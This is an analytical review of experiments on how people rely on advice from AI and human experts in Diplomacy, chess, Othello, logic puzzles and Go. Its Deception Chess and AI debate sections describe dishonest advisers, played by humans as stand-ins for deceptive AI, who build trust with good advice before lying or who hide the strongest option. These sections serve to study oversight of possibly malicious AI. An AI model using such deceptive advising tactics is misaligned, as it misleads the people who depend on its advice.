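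The researchers' main evidence is how closely novices' orders matched the advice. Agreement is the share of a player's orders that PHOLUS also recommended, and equivalence is the share of turns on which every order matched. If a player with three units gives two of the recommended orders, agreement is 67% and the turn doesn't count as equivalent. At the start of a turn, novices' agreement averaged 80% and equivalence 46%. By the end, agreement had fallen by 10% and equivalence by 8%.

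If these are percentage points, about 70% of novices' final orders still matched the advice, more than twice the acceptance rate. The fall shows that novices didn't always end up with PHOLUS's moves, but it doesn't show that they examined the advice and judged it bad. Another player might have talked them out of a move, or PHOLUS might have changed its recommendation after a message.

The high agreement at the start is also puzzling, since people who barely know the rules would be unlikely to match 80% of CICERO's moves on their own. Perhaps they had already seen the advice when they entered their plans, in which case much of their reliance came before the first measurement. PHOLUS may instead have adapted its advice to those plans. If so, the agreement partly reflects the adviser following the player.

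Players enter moves before and after negotiating, as in a propose-then-revise design, but they also hear from their rivals in between, so the advice may not be why they change a move. To separate the two influences, researchers could calculate what PHOLUS would have recommended on the turns without advice and count how often players switched to those moves anyway. If players switched to PHOLUS's moves in 15% of disagreements with advice and 10% without it, the advice would account for only 5 percentage points.

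To test whether novices followed advice blindly, researchers would also need to compare how often they accepted good and bad advice. CICERO's estimates are a poor standard for judging the advice because PHOLUS uses them to choose its recommendations, so almost all of them would count as good.

### Did veterans rely too little?

Veterans' response to move advice is stronger evidence of under-reliance. They accepted only 6.4% of the advice, though it came from CICERO, which usually beats people. In the 24 earlier games, CICERO finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power, and this held for every power. The difference was smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

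But veterans probably did not accept some of the advice because they already planned to make the same moves. In the survey after the game, experienced players said the advice often matched the moves they had in mind. These cases are not under-reliance. Gu and colleagues report agreement with the advice for novices but not for veterans, so it is unclear how much of the other 93.6% of the advice veterans actually rejected.

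Veterans also complained that the advice could be short-sighted in complicated situations and didn't account for how allies would work together. CICERO's results come from games where it chose every move and wrote every message, so a player who takes one of its moves in the middle of a different plan can't expect the same benefit. Similarly, a club chess player may be unable to follow up an engine's best move.

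Convention may also have put veterans off some good moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses Diplodocus, a program Meta built for a version of Diplomacy without conversation. Diplodocus often gave up areas that people would consider vital to defend so that it could push into territory that was easier to hold. In one game, it entered an Austrian home centre early, which players often regard as an act of war. However, if the other players would see the move that way, their reaction counts against it, and a veteran may predict that reaction better than the program does.

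Veterans probably rejected some move advice that would have helped them. The acceptance rate alone can't show how much, and it almost certainly overstates the amount.

### Estimating the benefit when players compete

To estimate whether advice improved results, Gu and colleagues used a linear regression that predicts how many supply centres a player gains or loses on a turn:

gain = constant + power + turns passed + experience + advice

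Each term on the right is an estimated effect. The equation includes the power because some powers are much easier to play than others. In games among copies of CICERO, playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres to the final total, while the most useful form of communication added about 0.2, with a margin of error that included zero.

Receiving no advice had an effect of about −0.05 centres a turn, which would add up to −0.7 centres over 14 turns, the usual length of the earlier games. Move advice had a slight positive effect, and move and message advice together had the largest. Message advice alone was associated with worse results in the latest version of the paper, though in the first version Gu and colleagues described it as no different from no advice.

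Players often gain at their rivals' expense, but the regression has no term for whether a player's rivals had advice. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because players with advice were no more likely than those without it to face advised rivals. The omission therefore doesn't systematically favour either group, though it does affect what the estimate means.

Suppose two neighbours compete for territory, and each has a 50% chance of receiving advice. If only one has it, that player takes a centre from the other. If both or neither have it, nothing changes. Players with advice then gain 0.5 centres on average and players without it lose 0.5, so advice appears to be worth a whole centre, even though neither player would gain if both had it. The regression estimates the advantage of having advice when some rivals lack it, and can't show what would happen if everyone had it.

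A player who learns of a good plan from the advice on one turn may still be following it on the next, when the software shows no advice. This would make the difference between the conditions look smaller than it is.

CICERO's presence among the opponents might have made PHOLUS's advice more useful than it would be in a game among people. If each of the 41 people took one seat, CICERO played about half of the 84 powers. The advice relies on CICERO's predictions of what others will do, which are likely to be more accurate when CICERO is also playing many of the other powers.

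### Whether novices caught up with veterans

Gu and colleagues conclude that advice let novices perform as well as veterans, and sometimes better. In the regression, the benefit of advice roughly offsets the disadvantage of inexperience. But the listed terms include no interaction between experience and advice, so the effect of advice is assumed to be the same for both groups. Under that assumption, veterans who also receive advice stay ahead of novices who receive it.

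The researchers also point to five games in which novices received both kinds of advice. Only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they had at the start. Normally, three or four of the seven players are eliminated. If each game had one novice with that normal risk, at most one would be eliminated by chance between 11% and 29% of the time. The result is more impressive if unaided novices usually do worse than average, as the researchers say they do, but the experiment had no group of novices who played whole games without advice.

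So novices with advice may well have matched veterans without it, but 12 games are too few to establish this, especially since CICERO won eight of them.

Gu and colleagues also suggest that reading advice can help players who don't follow it, but the regression doesn't establish this. It compares turns with and without advice, whether or not players followed it, so the benefit could come entirely from the advice they followed. The suggestion is still plausible, since a recommendation to defend a border may alert a player to a threat, which the player then handles by negotiating.

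### Warnings about other players' promises

An adviser could also help players judge the messages they receive. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues built a program that looks for proposals that seem too good to be true. It uses CICERO's value estimates to calculate three quantities, which the invented French example can illustrate:

- **Bait** is what the player would gain by accepting the proposal if the other side kept its promise. For France, this is 6 − 4 = 2 centres.
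- **Switch** is what the player would lose if they accepted and the other side broke its promise, here 6 − 2 = 4.
- **Edge** is what the other side would gain by deceiving the player. If Italy can expect 5 centres when France falls for the trick and 3 when it doesn't, the edge is 2.

A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, including 80 that the players had marked as lies. It caught about 24% of the lies, and 95% of its warnings were correct. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 55% but flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than 10% of its warnings were correct. In a larger collection that included games with CICERO, reviewers judged about 73% of the classifier's warnings to be correct.

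Such warnings are attention signals, but the researchers have not tested them in live games. A test would need to measure how players treat messages without a warning, since players might assume those messages are honest even though the program misses about three quarters of the lies.

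## Chess advisers who may be weak or dishonest

Experienced Diplomacy players accepted little of a strong program's advice. Players can be just as reluctant to take a person's advice, so the reluctance doesn't depend on distrust of machines.

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, gave human advice to 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. Participants judged 20 positions from real games, in two rounds of ten. For each position, they chose which side was ahead and whether its lead was 0.7 pawns (roughly a 60% chance of winning) or 2.4 pawns (about 80%). The study used chess engines to determine the right answers.

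The experiment followed the propose-then-revise design. Participants had eight minutes to give initial answers to ten positions. They then saw one adviser's answers to the same positions, without reasons, and had four minutes to revise their own. In one round the adviser was an International Master (the title below grandmaster) rated 2335, who was right in 75% of positions. In the other, the adviser was an unrated casual player who was right in 15%, which is worse than guessing.

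The researchers told 54 participants which adviser they had in each round. They told the other 48 only that the two advisers were equally likely. Nobody learned how accurate either adviser was, but every participant had a lower rating than the master.

### Equal gains and unequal losses

Bouacida and colleagues divided the participants by rating into a stronger and a weaker half. Most of the weaker half had no official rating. The table shows how often each half was right in the round with the master's advice.

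| Players | Before advice | After advice | Gain | Further gain available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 32.9% | 42.5% | 9.6 points | 30.0 points |
| Stronger half | 41.2% | 50.8% | 9.6 points | 22.0 points |

The last column shows how much better participants would have done by following an adviser whose average accuracy was higher than their own. Nearly all of them would then have copied the master and scored 75%. The weaker players started 8.3 points further below that score than the stronger players. Both halves improved by the same amount, so this difference remained. The weaker players achieved about 24% of the improvement available to them, compared with 30% for the stronger players.

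The weaker players' larger loss doesn't mean that they were more stubborn. If two groups make equal progress towards the same score, the group that started lower must fall further short of it. Bouacida and colleagues present the larger loss as a reason why advice failed to narrow the gap between the halves, but the larger loss and the unnarrowed gap are almost the same fact.

The figures of 30 and 22 points also include participants who didn't know who was advising them. These participants could have benefited from the master only by copying the amateur too, and the calculation leaves out the rounds in which copying the amateur would have hurt. For participants who knew their adviser, the missed gains were 27.7 points in the weaker half and 21.1 in the stronger half, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.14). The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how little advice people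 had taken.

The researchers' planned test compared two pairings of players and advisers. Average accuracy was 40.5% when the weaker half had the master and the stronger half had the amateur, and 38.4% the other way round (p = 0.37). The sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 6 points. But if everyone had known which adviser they had, copied the master and ignored the amateur, the pairings would have differed by only about 5 points, half the gap in unaided accuracy between the two halves over all 20 positions. The test could therefore have missed a real narrowing of the gap, even a complete one among players who knew which adviser they had. The researchers' regressions all estimated larger gains for weaker players, but none of the estimates reached the usual threshold for significance.

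### Keeping an answer against an expert

The evidence that players used too little advice is stronger. The next table covers only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the adviser's.

| Players | Adviser | Kept own answer | Switched to the advice | Moved part of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | Known master | 46.8% | 39.2% | 12.3% |
| Stronger half | Known master | 52.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% |
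| Weaker half | Known amateur | 78.8% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| Stronger half | Known amateur | 83.9% | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Weaker half | Not identified | 64.3% | 27.3% | 6.3% |
| Stronger half | Not identified | 79.7% | 15.3% | 3.3% |

In the few remaining cases, participants moved further from the advice.

Players who disagreed with a known master kept their own answer about half of the time. Some of those answers were right, so this is not a rate of under-reliance, but most were probably wrong. The master was right in 75% of positions overall, and weaker players agreed with him from the start in 33.5%. Even if he was right every time they agreed, he must have been right in at least 62% of their disagreements, and the players in at most 38%. For the stronger half, he must have been right in at least 57% of disagreements, and the players in at most 43%. Always switching would have been the better policy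 for both groups.

Weaker players kept their own answers slightly less often than stronger players, but they also switched completely to the master's answer less often. They more often chose an answer between the two. Only the exact answer could earn money, so a compromise earned nothing whenever the master was right. Compromising is sensible when someone estimates a quantity such as a person's weight, because a close answer is better than a distant one. The weaker half made only about 21 compromises and the stronger half 4, too few to conclude much about the difference.

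It isn't clear why players held on to their answers. They could hardly have thought they were better than the master, since players know from their chess ratings how they compare with others. Bouacida and colleagues asked how much participants liked to be in control, using statements such as "I enjoy making my own decisions," but the responses didn't predict who kept their evaluations. Answering first may have made people more attached to their answers, although the researchers note that it's unclear whether this design leads to more or less advice-taking than showing the advice from the start.

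The reward was also small. The researchers picked one of each participant's 40 answers at random and paid $10 in vouchers if it was right. Each right answer was so worth 25 cents on average, and a switch that raised the chance of being right by 30 percentage points was worth 7.5 cents. A player might give that up for the satisfaction of working out the position alone.

Bouacida and colleagues chose human advisers partly because chess players treat engine analysis as the gold standard. The same players might have deferred much more to an engine, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

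### An adviser of unknown quality

Players who knew whether their adviser was the master or the amateur used the label well, following the master's advice three to four times as often as the amateur's. In the card game with random arrows, the label was unrelated to the quality of the advice.

Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that participants could tell the master's advice from the amateur's when it was unlabeled. Participants also didn't follow advice noticeably more or less in positions that people found hard.

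An adviser who is equally likely to be the master or the amateur is right 45% of the time on average. Over both rounds, weaker players were right 31% of the time before advice, so copying every answer would have raised their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. They switched to the adviser's answer in only 27.3% of disagreements, so they relied on the advice too little, as players did with the weaker AI advisers in Connect Four.

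Stronger players treated the unidentified adviser almost like the known amateur. They lost much less by doing so, because they were already right 42% of the time and would have gained only 3 points by copying everything. Their caution also protected them from the amateur's answers.

### Two games of Deception Chess

The Lebanese advisers all tried to give correct advice, though one rarely did. In Deception Chess, some advisers want the player to lose. A weak player faces a computer opponent and discusses each move with three stronger players, two of whom are secretly dishonest. Ideally, the opponent would almost always beat the player but lose to the advisers, so the player could expect to win only by using good advice.

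The game is meant as an analogy for doing AI research with help from a possibly malicious AI. LordWilmgaddark explained in *Deception chess*, a recruiting post on Chess.com, that the researcher would have to tell the AI's good advice from its bad.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), posted on the discussion site LessWrong, reports the first game. Zane organised only one more. Both games took place over online chat with a three-hour limit.

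| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 | Roughly 1900 |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | Just over 2 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |

The ratings for Game 1 are Zane's estimates on the US Chess Federation scale, while those for Game 2 come from Chess.com, so the two sets aren't comparable. The games are more useful as examples of how deception can succeed or fail than as evidence of how often it works, since there are only two and their players, opponents and advisers differ.

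Zane estimated that Alex was about 400 rating points weaker than the opponent and would score about 9% playing alone. The win is less impressive than those estimates suggest, because the opponent gave away pawns and Zane had been unable to find an opponent that would reliably beat Alex.

Zane was the honest adviser. One of the dishonest advisers, who used the name Aphyer, gave mostly good advice at the start to betray Alex later. On move 21, Zane recommended putting the queen in the centre of the board. Aphyer also thought this was the best move, but warned Alex that the queen might have no escape and suggested that Zane was plotting against Alex. Alex chose a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the danger Aphyer had made up was real and that the quieter move was best, so the lie had kept Alex from following Zane's honest but mistaken advice.

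Nine moves later, Zane proposed a pawn advance that would have led to a simple, winning endgame, but it looked like a sacrifice and everyone distrusted it. The opponent collapsed before Aphyer could do serious damage. After the game, Alex thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggestions than to think of good moves alone. Alex also took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. This was reasonable, because one of them had to be honest, but the honest adviser could still overlook a problem. On move 17, Alex made White's first big mistake of the game by accepting a pawn advance that the other dishonest adviser had suggested and nobody had seriously opposed.

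By the end of Game 2, Max was sure that one adviser, Blake, was lying. Max hadn't realised that there were two liars, but on learning this identified the other with 90% confidence. Max still lost, whereas the player who misidentified the honest adviser won. On move 22, Blake suggested that Max take a rook, and the honest adviser, Conor, called it a horrible blunder. Max feared running out of time and took the rook at once, which allowed the opponent to capture Max's queen.

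### Why bad advice doesn't prove dishonesty

Chris Land, a chess master who volunteered for the games, observed that almost any human advice can look deceptive against a reasonably strong opponent, even if the adviser means well. A bad suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the adviser is lying.

Suppose one of three advisers is honest. The honest adviser recommends a bad move 20% of the time, and the dishonest ones do so 40% of the time, mixing lies with good advice to win trust. Each adviser starts with a 33% chance of being the honest one. A single bad recommendation lowers that chance only to 20%, and a single good one raises it only to 40%. These figures assume that the player can recognise a bad move after playing it, which a beginner often can't. If a dishonest adviser gives the same advice as an honest one would for the first 20 moves, the player learns nothing from those moves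 about who is honest.

Land also described how an adviser can deceive without defending a terrible move, by comparing a weak move with even weaker ones and never mentioning the strong one. Land often offers students a choice of three moves in a position where a fourth gives immediate checkmate, and they choose from the three. Alex's method of comparing suggestions would be vulnerable to this, because Alex played only moves that at least one adviser had suggested.

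Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) provide more systematic evidence that honesty can be a disadvantage for an adviser. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, an adviser who used disinformation strategically swayed participants more than an honest rival did. Their analysis suggests that disinformation helps an adviser when people are ignoring them. Aphyer's plan, by contrast, relied on honesty until Alex was ready to trust a lie.

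### Confusion about the rules

Max didn't fully understand chess notation, the letters and numbers that players use to describe moves. On move 15, he mistakenly advanced a different pawn from the one the advisers recommended. An early bishop move may also have been a misunderstanding. Zane listed this confusion and the short time limit as problems with the test, which started an argument in the comments on LessWrong.

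One reader replied that both belonged in the test, because people who rely on much more capable advisers will be confused and short of time, and a good adviser should foresee their mistakes. The reader added that an honest adviser could have stopped the game to teach Max the notation. If fear of dishonest advisers prevented that, the game had shown a real harm of deception.

Another reader accepted this argument about time but not about notation, because a beginner who kept confusing the moves would lose even if all three advisers were honest. This reader compared it to giving a hard programming task and an AI adviser to someone who had never written code. The first reader thought the programming task might be a better test than chess, because people may understand the real problem no better than that novice understands programming.

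Zane agreed that the short time limit was part of the design, though a longer one would probably have been more realistic. The confusion about notation was unintended, and Zane doubted that AI research has a similar problem, because people there at least know what they are trying to achieve.

A game could measure whether beginners can win with advisers who may be lying, or how much harm the lies do, and the argument mixes up the two. Max's confusion is part of the answer to the first question. Measuring the harm requires having the same kind of beginner also play with three honest advisers, under the same time limit. If beginners lost nearly as often with honest advisers, the lies would explain little. Deception was at least partly responsible for the move that lost Max the queen, since Blake recommended it and Conor objected, but a hurried beginner might have taken the rook without any encouragement.

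### Questioning a dishonest adviser

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) tried a shorter version in which readers chose a single move after reading advice from two "AIs", one truthful and one deceptive. Willis wrote the advice for both, so it too came from a human.

In one position, readers saw a fixed debate. A player rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation and another rated 1900 on Chess.com both preferred the deceptive character's move. Their choices are weak evidence about deception, because Willis later conceded that the two moves were close in strength. Another reader correctly guessed the truthful character's move, partly because it looked like something Willis had found with a computer.

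The other position had a clearer answer, and readers could ask questions. The truthful character's move gave White an advantage of about two pawns, while the deceptive character's move left White about two pawns behind. One reader questioned both characters at length and pretended to reject both suggestions to see how each would respond, but still chose the losing move, 75% confident that the deceptive character was honest.

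The reader had looked for traps in several lines of play but had accepted the deceptive character's account of the most important line. The reader later said they had been far too confident and should have asked the truthful character at least two more questions. Willis thought asking the truthful character about the deceptive one's claims would have exposed the disagreement, but the reader would still have had to decide which character to believe.

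## How players perform once the advice is removed

A player who questions an adviser closely may learn something about the game even if they still choose the wrong move. To find out, an experimenter has to test the player without the adviser. The Connect Four players whose performance levelled off as they copied the strongest adviser might have played much worse without it.

If researchers choose at random which players get help, a later difference in performance between the groups is probably an effect of the help. But when players choose for themselves, the groups may have differed from the start, because people who ask for help may be weaker, keener or less patient than people who don't.

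### Asking for a move or explaining a plan

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (October 2026) describes two experiments in which people chatted with the language model GPT-5.5 about one puzzle and then solved similar ones alone. The model had instructions to coach but could give the answer to anyone who asked. The researchers gave it a picture of the board and the best next move, so that differences in the conversations would not come from the quality of its advice.

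In the first experiment, 139 people made one move alone in a Connect Four puzzle and could consult the AI about the rest. They then played a second puzzle without the AI and scored one point for each of three moves that was the best available. The researchers had screened out people who called themselves skilled at the game and people who found the best first move and felt sure of it.

Three language models labelled each message by its purpose, such as requesting a solution ("What should I do now?") or thinking aloud ("I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities, diagonally"). Their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on requests for solutions, and less closely on thinking aloud.

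The 79 people who found at least two of the three best moves on their own had thought aloud in a larger share of their messages than the other 60 (p = 0.011). They had also asked for solutions, but more often included their reasoning with the request. Participants sent fewer than three messages each on average, and the researchers compared every kind of message without correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers treated the result as a hypothesis to test in a second game.

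That game was Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs on a 64-square board, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. This time, 111 people had to send at least five messages during the first puzzle and then played two puzzles alone. The table shows how the behaviours in their conversations correlated with their final disc counts.

| Behaviour | Discs with the AI | Discs alone afterwards |
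|---|---|---|
| Player thinks aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Player asks for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| AI describes the position | n/a | +0.23 |
| AI names the best move | n/a | −0.24 |

Asking the AI for the move was associated with better results while the AI was available and worse results after it was removed. The researchers chose the two player behaviours to test in advance, and both correlations with later play remained significant after correction. The two figures for the AI's behaviour are exploratory.

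One participant's first message was "Where?!" and the next four were all "now?", in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This player won the assisted puzzle with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another explained a plan to take a square next to a corner, and the AI pointed out that White could then capture along the diagonal. The player hadn't realised that diagonals counted, and the AI could correct the mistake only because the player had described the plan. They finished with 41 discs and then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

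### A null result for access to the AI

Another 100 people played all three Othello puzzles without AI, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on how people chose to chat. The AI helped substantially in the first puzzle, where people with it averaged 27.3 discs and people without it 21.5, though most still lost. Access to the AI for that one puzzle had little effect on later play, as those who had used it averaged only 0.25 discs more in the later puzzles (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09). It may have affected how people saw themselves, since those who had used it rated their unassisted play as more successful (2.95 out of 7, against 2.51).

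People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages averaged 1.78 discs more than the group without AI. This difference may not be a benefit of using the AI well, because it compares a selected part of one group with the whole of the other. Some of the people without AI would also have reasoned carefully if they'd had someone to talk to, and they may have played better than average too.

The researchers tried to rule out differences in ability by adjusting for participants' first moves, their confidence in those moves and their ratings of their own skill. The correlation with thinking aloud remained. But these measures barely predicted unassisted play even among people who never used the AI, so adjusting for them does little to rule out differences in ability. The researchers acknowledge that thinking aloud might simply indicate that a participant was already paying attention to the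 board.

The study established one causal link, between how players write and how the AI replies. The researchers rewrote real messages and ran them through the AI again with the same board and conversation. The AI named a move more often when they rewrote a message as a direct request for the next move, and described the position more often when they rewrote it as a question about the previous move. To show that changing how players write helps them learn, researchers would have to run an experiment in which they tell a random half of players to state a plan before asking anything.

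### When help gets cheaper

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (August 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which changing the price of AI help changed people's use of it. Participants put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with AI help available to some of them, then alone again.

Each request revealed the correct place of one randomly chosen object. The "AI" was simulated and always right. Players earned one point for each puzzle they solved and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random and analysed data from 124 people.

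| Group | People | Requests per person | Gain in correct objects per minute, first to last phase | Time per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | n/a | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive requests | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap requests | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

People who faced a low price for requests made twice as many as those who faced a higher one. The price may have caused this difference, since participants didn't choose it and weaker or lazier people were no more likely to get the low price. The difference could still be due to chance, because it is significant only by a lenient test (one-sided p < 0.10), and a two-sided test would give p of about 0.14. The evidence that people gained less with cheap requests than with no AI is weaker still.

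The times in the last phase are better evidence. People who had had cheap help were slower than both other groups (p ≤ 0.01), though just as accurate. However, the researchers removed eight people whose reports of their AI use didn't match the logs. Removing them after random assignment could have made the groups less comparable, because such mismatches would rarely occur in the group without AI.

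The 49 people who had asked the AI for help later did worse alone than the 75 who had not. Those 75 were the 42 who had no AI and 33 who had it but never used it. Because the 49 chose to ask, asking may not have caused the difference.

In an invented example, help has no effect on learning. Fifty strong solvers end at 4.2 objects a minute and 50 weak ones at 3.2, whether or not they ask for help. If 15 of the strong solvers and 35 of the weak ones ask, those who ask end at an average of 3.5 and the others at 3.9. This gap of 0.4 is nearly as large as the real one of 0.44, and it arises only because weak solvers asked more often.

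The researchers also found that people who spent more of the middle phase working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference once they controlled for initial ability. The estimated benefit of waiting was only just distinguishable from zero, and participants chose how long to wait, so waiting may not have caused the improvement. If it did, that would suggest designing advisers to delay help rather than limit it.

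A random price can in principle also reveal the effect of asking for help. Economists call such a price an instrument, meaning something that changes how much help people use but affects their later skill in no other way. Low prices led to 3.3 more requests and 0.34 objects a minute less improvement than high prices, so each extra request would have reduced improvement by about 0.1 objects a minute. The effect of the price on requests is far too uncertain here for that estimate to be reliable. In a larger experiment, this method would separate the harm done by asking from the differences between people who ask and people who don't.

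### Who has their games analysed

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,251 people on Lichess, without a random price for advice. Anyone on the site can have Stockfish review a finished game for free, move by move. The player gets the engine's opinion and then plays the next game without it. This isn't reliance in the strict sense, because nobody has to accept or reject a move during the review. Because the site doesn't reveal who requested a review, Riedl and Bogert used games against bots, where the request probably came from the human player, and followed each person for up to 50 games.

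Players had 15% of these games reviewed. They had 21% of their wins reviewed but only 11% of their losses, though losses presumably contain more mistakes to learn from. Stronger players were more likely than weaker ones to review their losses.

On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, where the average was 88, each reviewed loss was associated with an improvement of 0.05 points in later games and each reviewed win with a decline of 0.05. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert interpreted this as an effect on learning. In the revised version, they try to remove the influence of motivation, and both effects fall to zero. They now conclude that the players who review their losses are the ones who would have improved anyway.

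Self-selection is a likely explanation, but the estimate of zero is less secure than it looks. Riedl and Bogert used two instruments. The first was whether the player had ever used the review feature before, as a sign of knowing that it existed. The second was how many games other people had reviewed that day, as a sign that the service was working properly. Keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so the first instrument may reflect the motivation it is meant to remove. It also can't be separated from past reviews, because anyone who has had a game reviewed has used the feature.

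Riedl and Bogert also argue that access to AI widens the gap between strong and weak players, because the stronger half gained 0.037 points per review and the weaker half gained 0.021. They did not correct these figures for self-selection. If reviews have no effect on average, the gap may have widened mostly through the efforts of players who were already improving faster.

### Help on demand or help rationed by the system

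The best evidence on chess training comes from a trial that randomly assigned the kind of help players received. Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani report it in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), which Knowledge at Wharton presents in *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* For 12 weeks, 216 members of chess clubs (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*) trained on an app in addition to their usual coaching. All had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger.

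In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all students played against an engine adjusted to their level. The app alerted them to important opportunities without revealing the move. After the student moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it with an explanation. One group had only these alerts and feedback, while the other could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

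The alerts were attention signals, and the button supplied action signals on request. Students who had only the alerts improved by 64%, while those who also had the button improved by 30%. If those percentages are increases in test scores, a student who started with 50 points would finish with 82 using alerts alone and 65 with both.

The trial assigned the button at random, so the button very probably caused the difference. The trial shows that adding one form of help made a training programme much less effective. It doesn't show that AI help is bad for learning, because both groups had AI help and both improved. In the full games that Poulidis and colleagues studied, players made worse moves straight after an action signal. In this trial, players with the button were still doing worse at the end of three months.

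The reason the button did so much harm is less certain, because students chose when to press it. The loss was concentrated among requests for help with positions that were difficult but solvable for the student, where searching for the move would have taught them most. This is consistent with the button replacing useful effort, though students who ask for help with such positions may differ from those who persist. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, so part of the gap could come from less practice rather than less thought in each game. A trial that required everyone to play the same number of games could separate these two explanations.

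INSEAD Knowledge reports that students with the button knew they were relying on the AI too much but still used it more as the weeks went on.

Similar harm has appeared in schools. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. The Othello players, who were no worse off afterwards, had used the AI for only one puzzle. The harm may build up as people get used to asking the AI for help, which would explain why it might not appear in a short experiment. But the studies differ in many other ways, so length of use is only one possible explanation.

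### Learning from moves or from analysis

Professional Go players had to learn from programs far stronger than themselves. In Go, players surround territory by placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals could study AlphaGo's moves but not how it evaluated them. From October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero, and study tools built on them, showed players a program's candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning after each one, and the moves it predicted would follow.

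*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared the two periods using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For each move, the researchers calculated a gap, which works like regret in Connect Four but uses Leela Zero's estimates of the player's chance of winning. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points. It hardly changed after AlphaGo appeared, but fell clearly once the open-source programs were available.

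Other things changed between 2014 and 2020, so a fall in the gap over that period is weak evidence by itself. Military service provides a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, during which players had little time for Go and no computer powerful enough to run the programs. Those who were serving when the programs arrived showed no improvement. After October 2017, the gap for players with access fell by 0.28 points more than for those in the army, give or take about 0.18. Shin and colleagues also checked players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no sign that service alone made their moves worse. This is much better evidence than a comparison of players who chose to use the programs with players who didn't, though it isn't a randomized trial.

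Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning rather than from its moves alone. Their figures give stronger evidence that people learn from the reasoning than that they don't learn from the moves alone. While only AlphaGo's moves were available, players outside the army improved by an estimated 0.08 points relative to those inside, with a margin of about 0.26 either way. That estimate is consistent with no learning, but also with almost as much learning as came later.

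The open-source programs gave players more opportunity to practice, as well as access to the programs' reasoning. DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, while a player with Leela Zero could analyze any position, including the mistakes in their own last game. This extra practice might have produced the improvement even if the programs had shown only moves.

Almost all of the improvement came in the first 50 moves, with no visible change from there to about move 140. Early positions recur from game to game, so a player can memorise a program's choices without understanding them. If players had absorbed general principles from the analysis, their play in later positions, which are mostly new, should have improved somewhat too. Using Leela Zero to evaluate play also complicates the result, since players who had studied with it may have picked up its preferences as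 well as its strengths.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that players need more than the move itself. In Das and Chernova's endgame trial, highlighting moves taught beginners no more than giving them no help, but fuller rationales improved their unaided play.

Even grandmasters may be able to learn from a program's ideas. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested four of them on chess puzzles before and after they studied concepts extracted from AlphaZero. Their scores rose by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Three of the grandmasters had 36 puzzles each and the fourth had 48, divided over three phases, so those gains probably amount to between one and five more puzzles solved. The study had no comparison group, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and answers were marked right only if they matched AlphaZero's. The scores therefore show that the grandmasters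 agreed with AlphaZero more often, but not whether they would win more games.

### Computers as opponents

A chess computer can also train a player without giving advice. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the first chess computers, which people bought to play against, and found that they helped players improve where human partners were scarce. The computers spread gradually, so the researchers could compare players who gained access at different times. *When the Scaffold Stays On* puts the gain at roughly 11 Elo points a year. This is a small gain, equivalent to scoring 51.6% against oneself a year earlier, but it appears in contests where computers are banned.

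A computer opponent never supplies the player's next move, so the player has to do all the searching that a best-move button makes unnecessary. Gaessler and Piezunka found a different drawback to training against computers. Players did not encounter the mistakes that humans typically make, and did not learn to exploit them.
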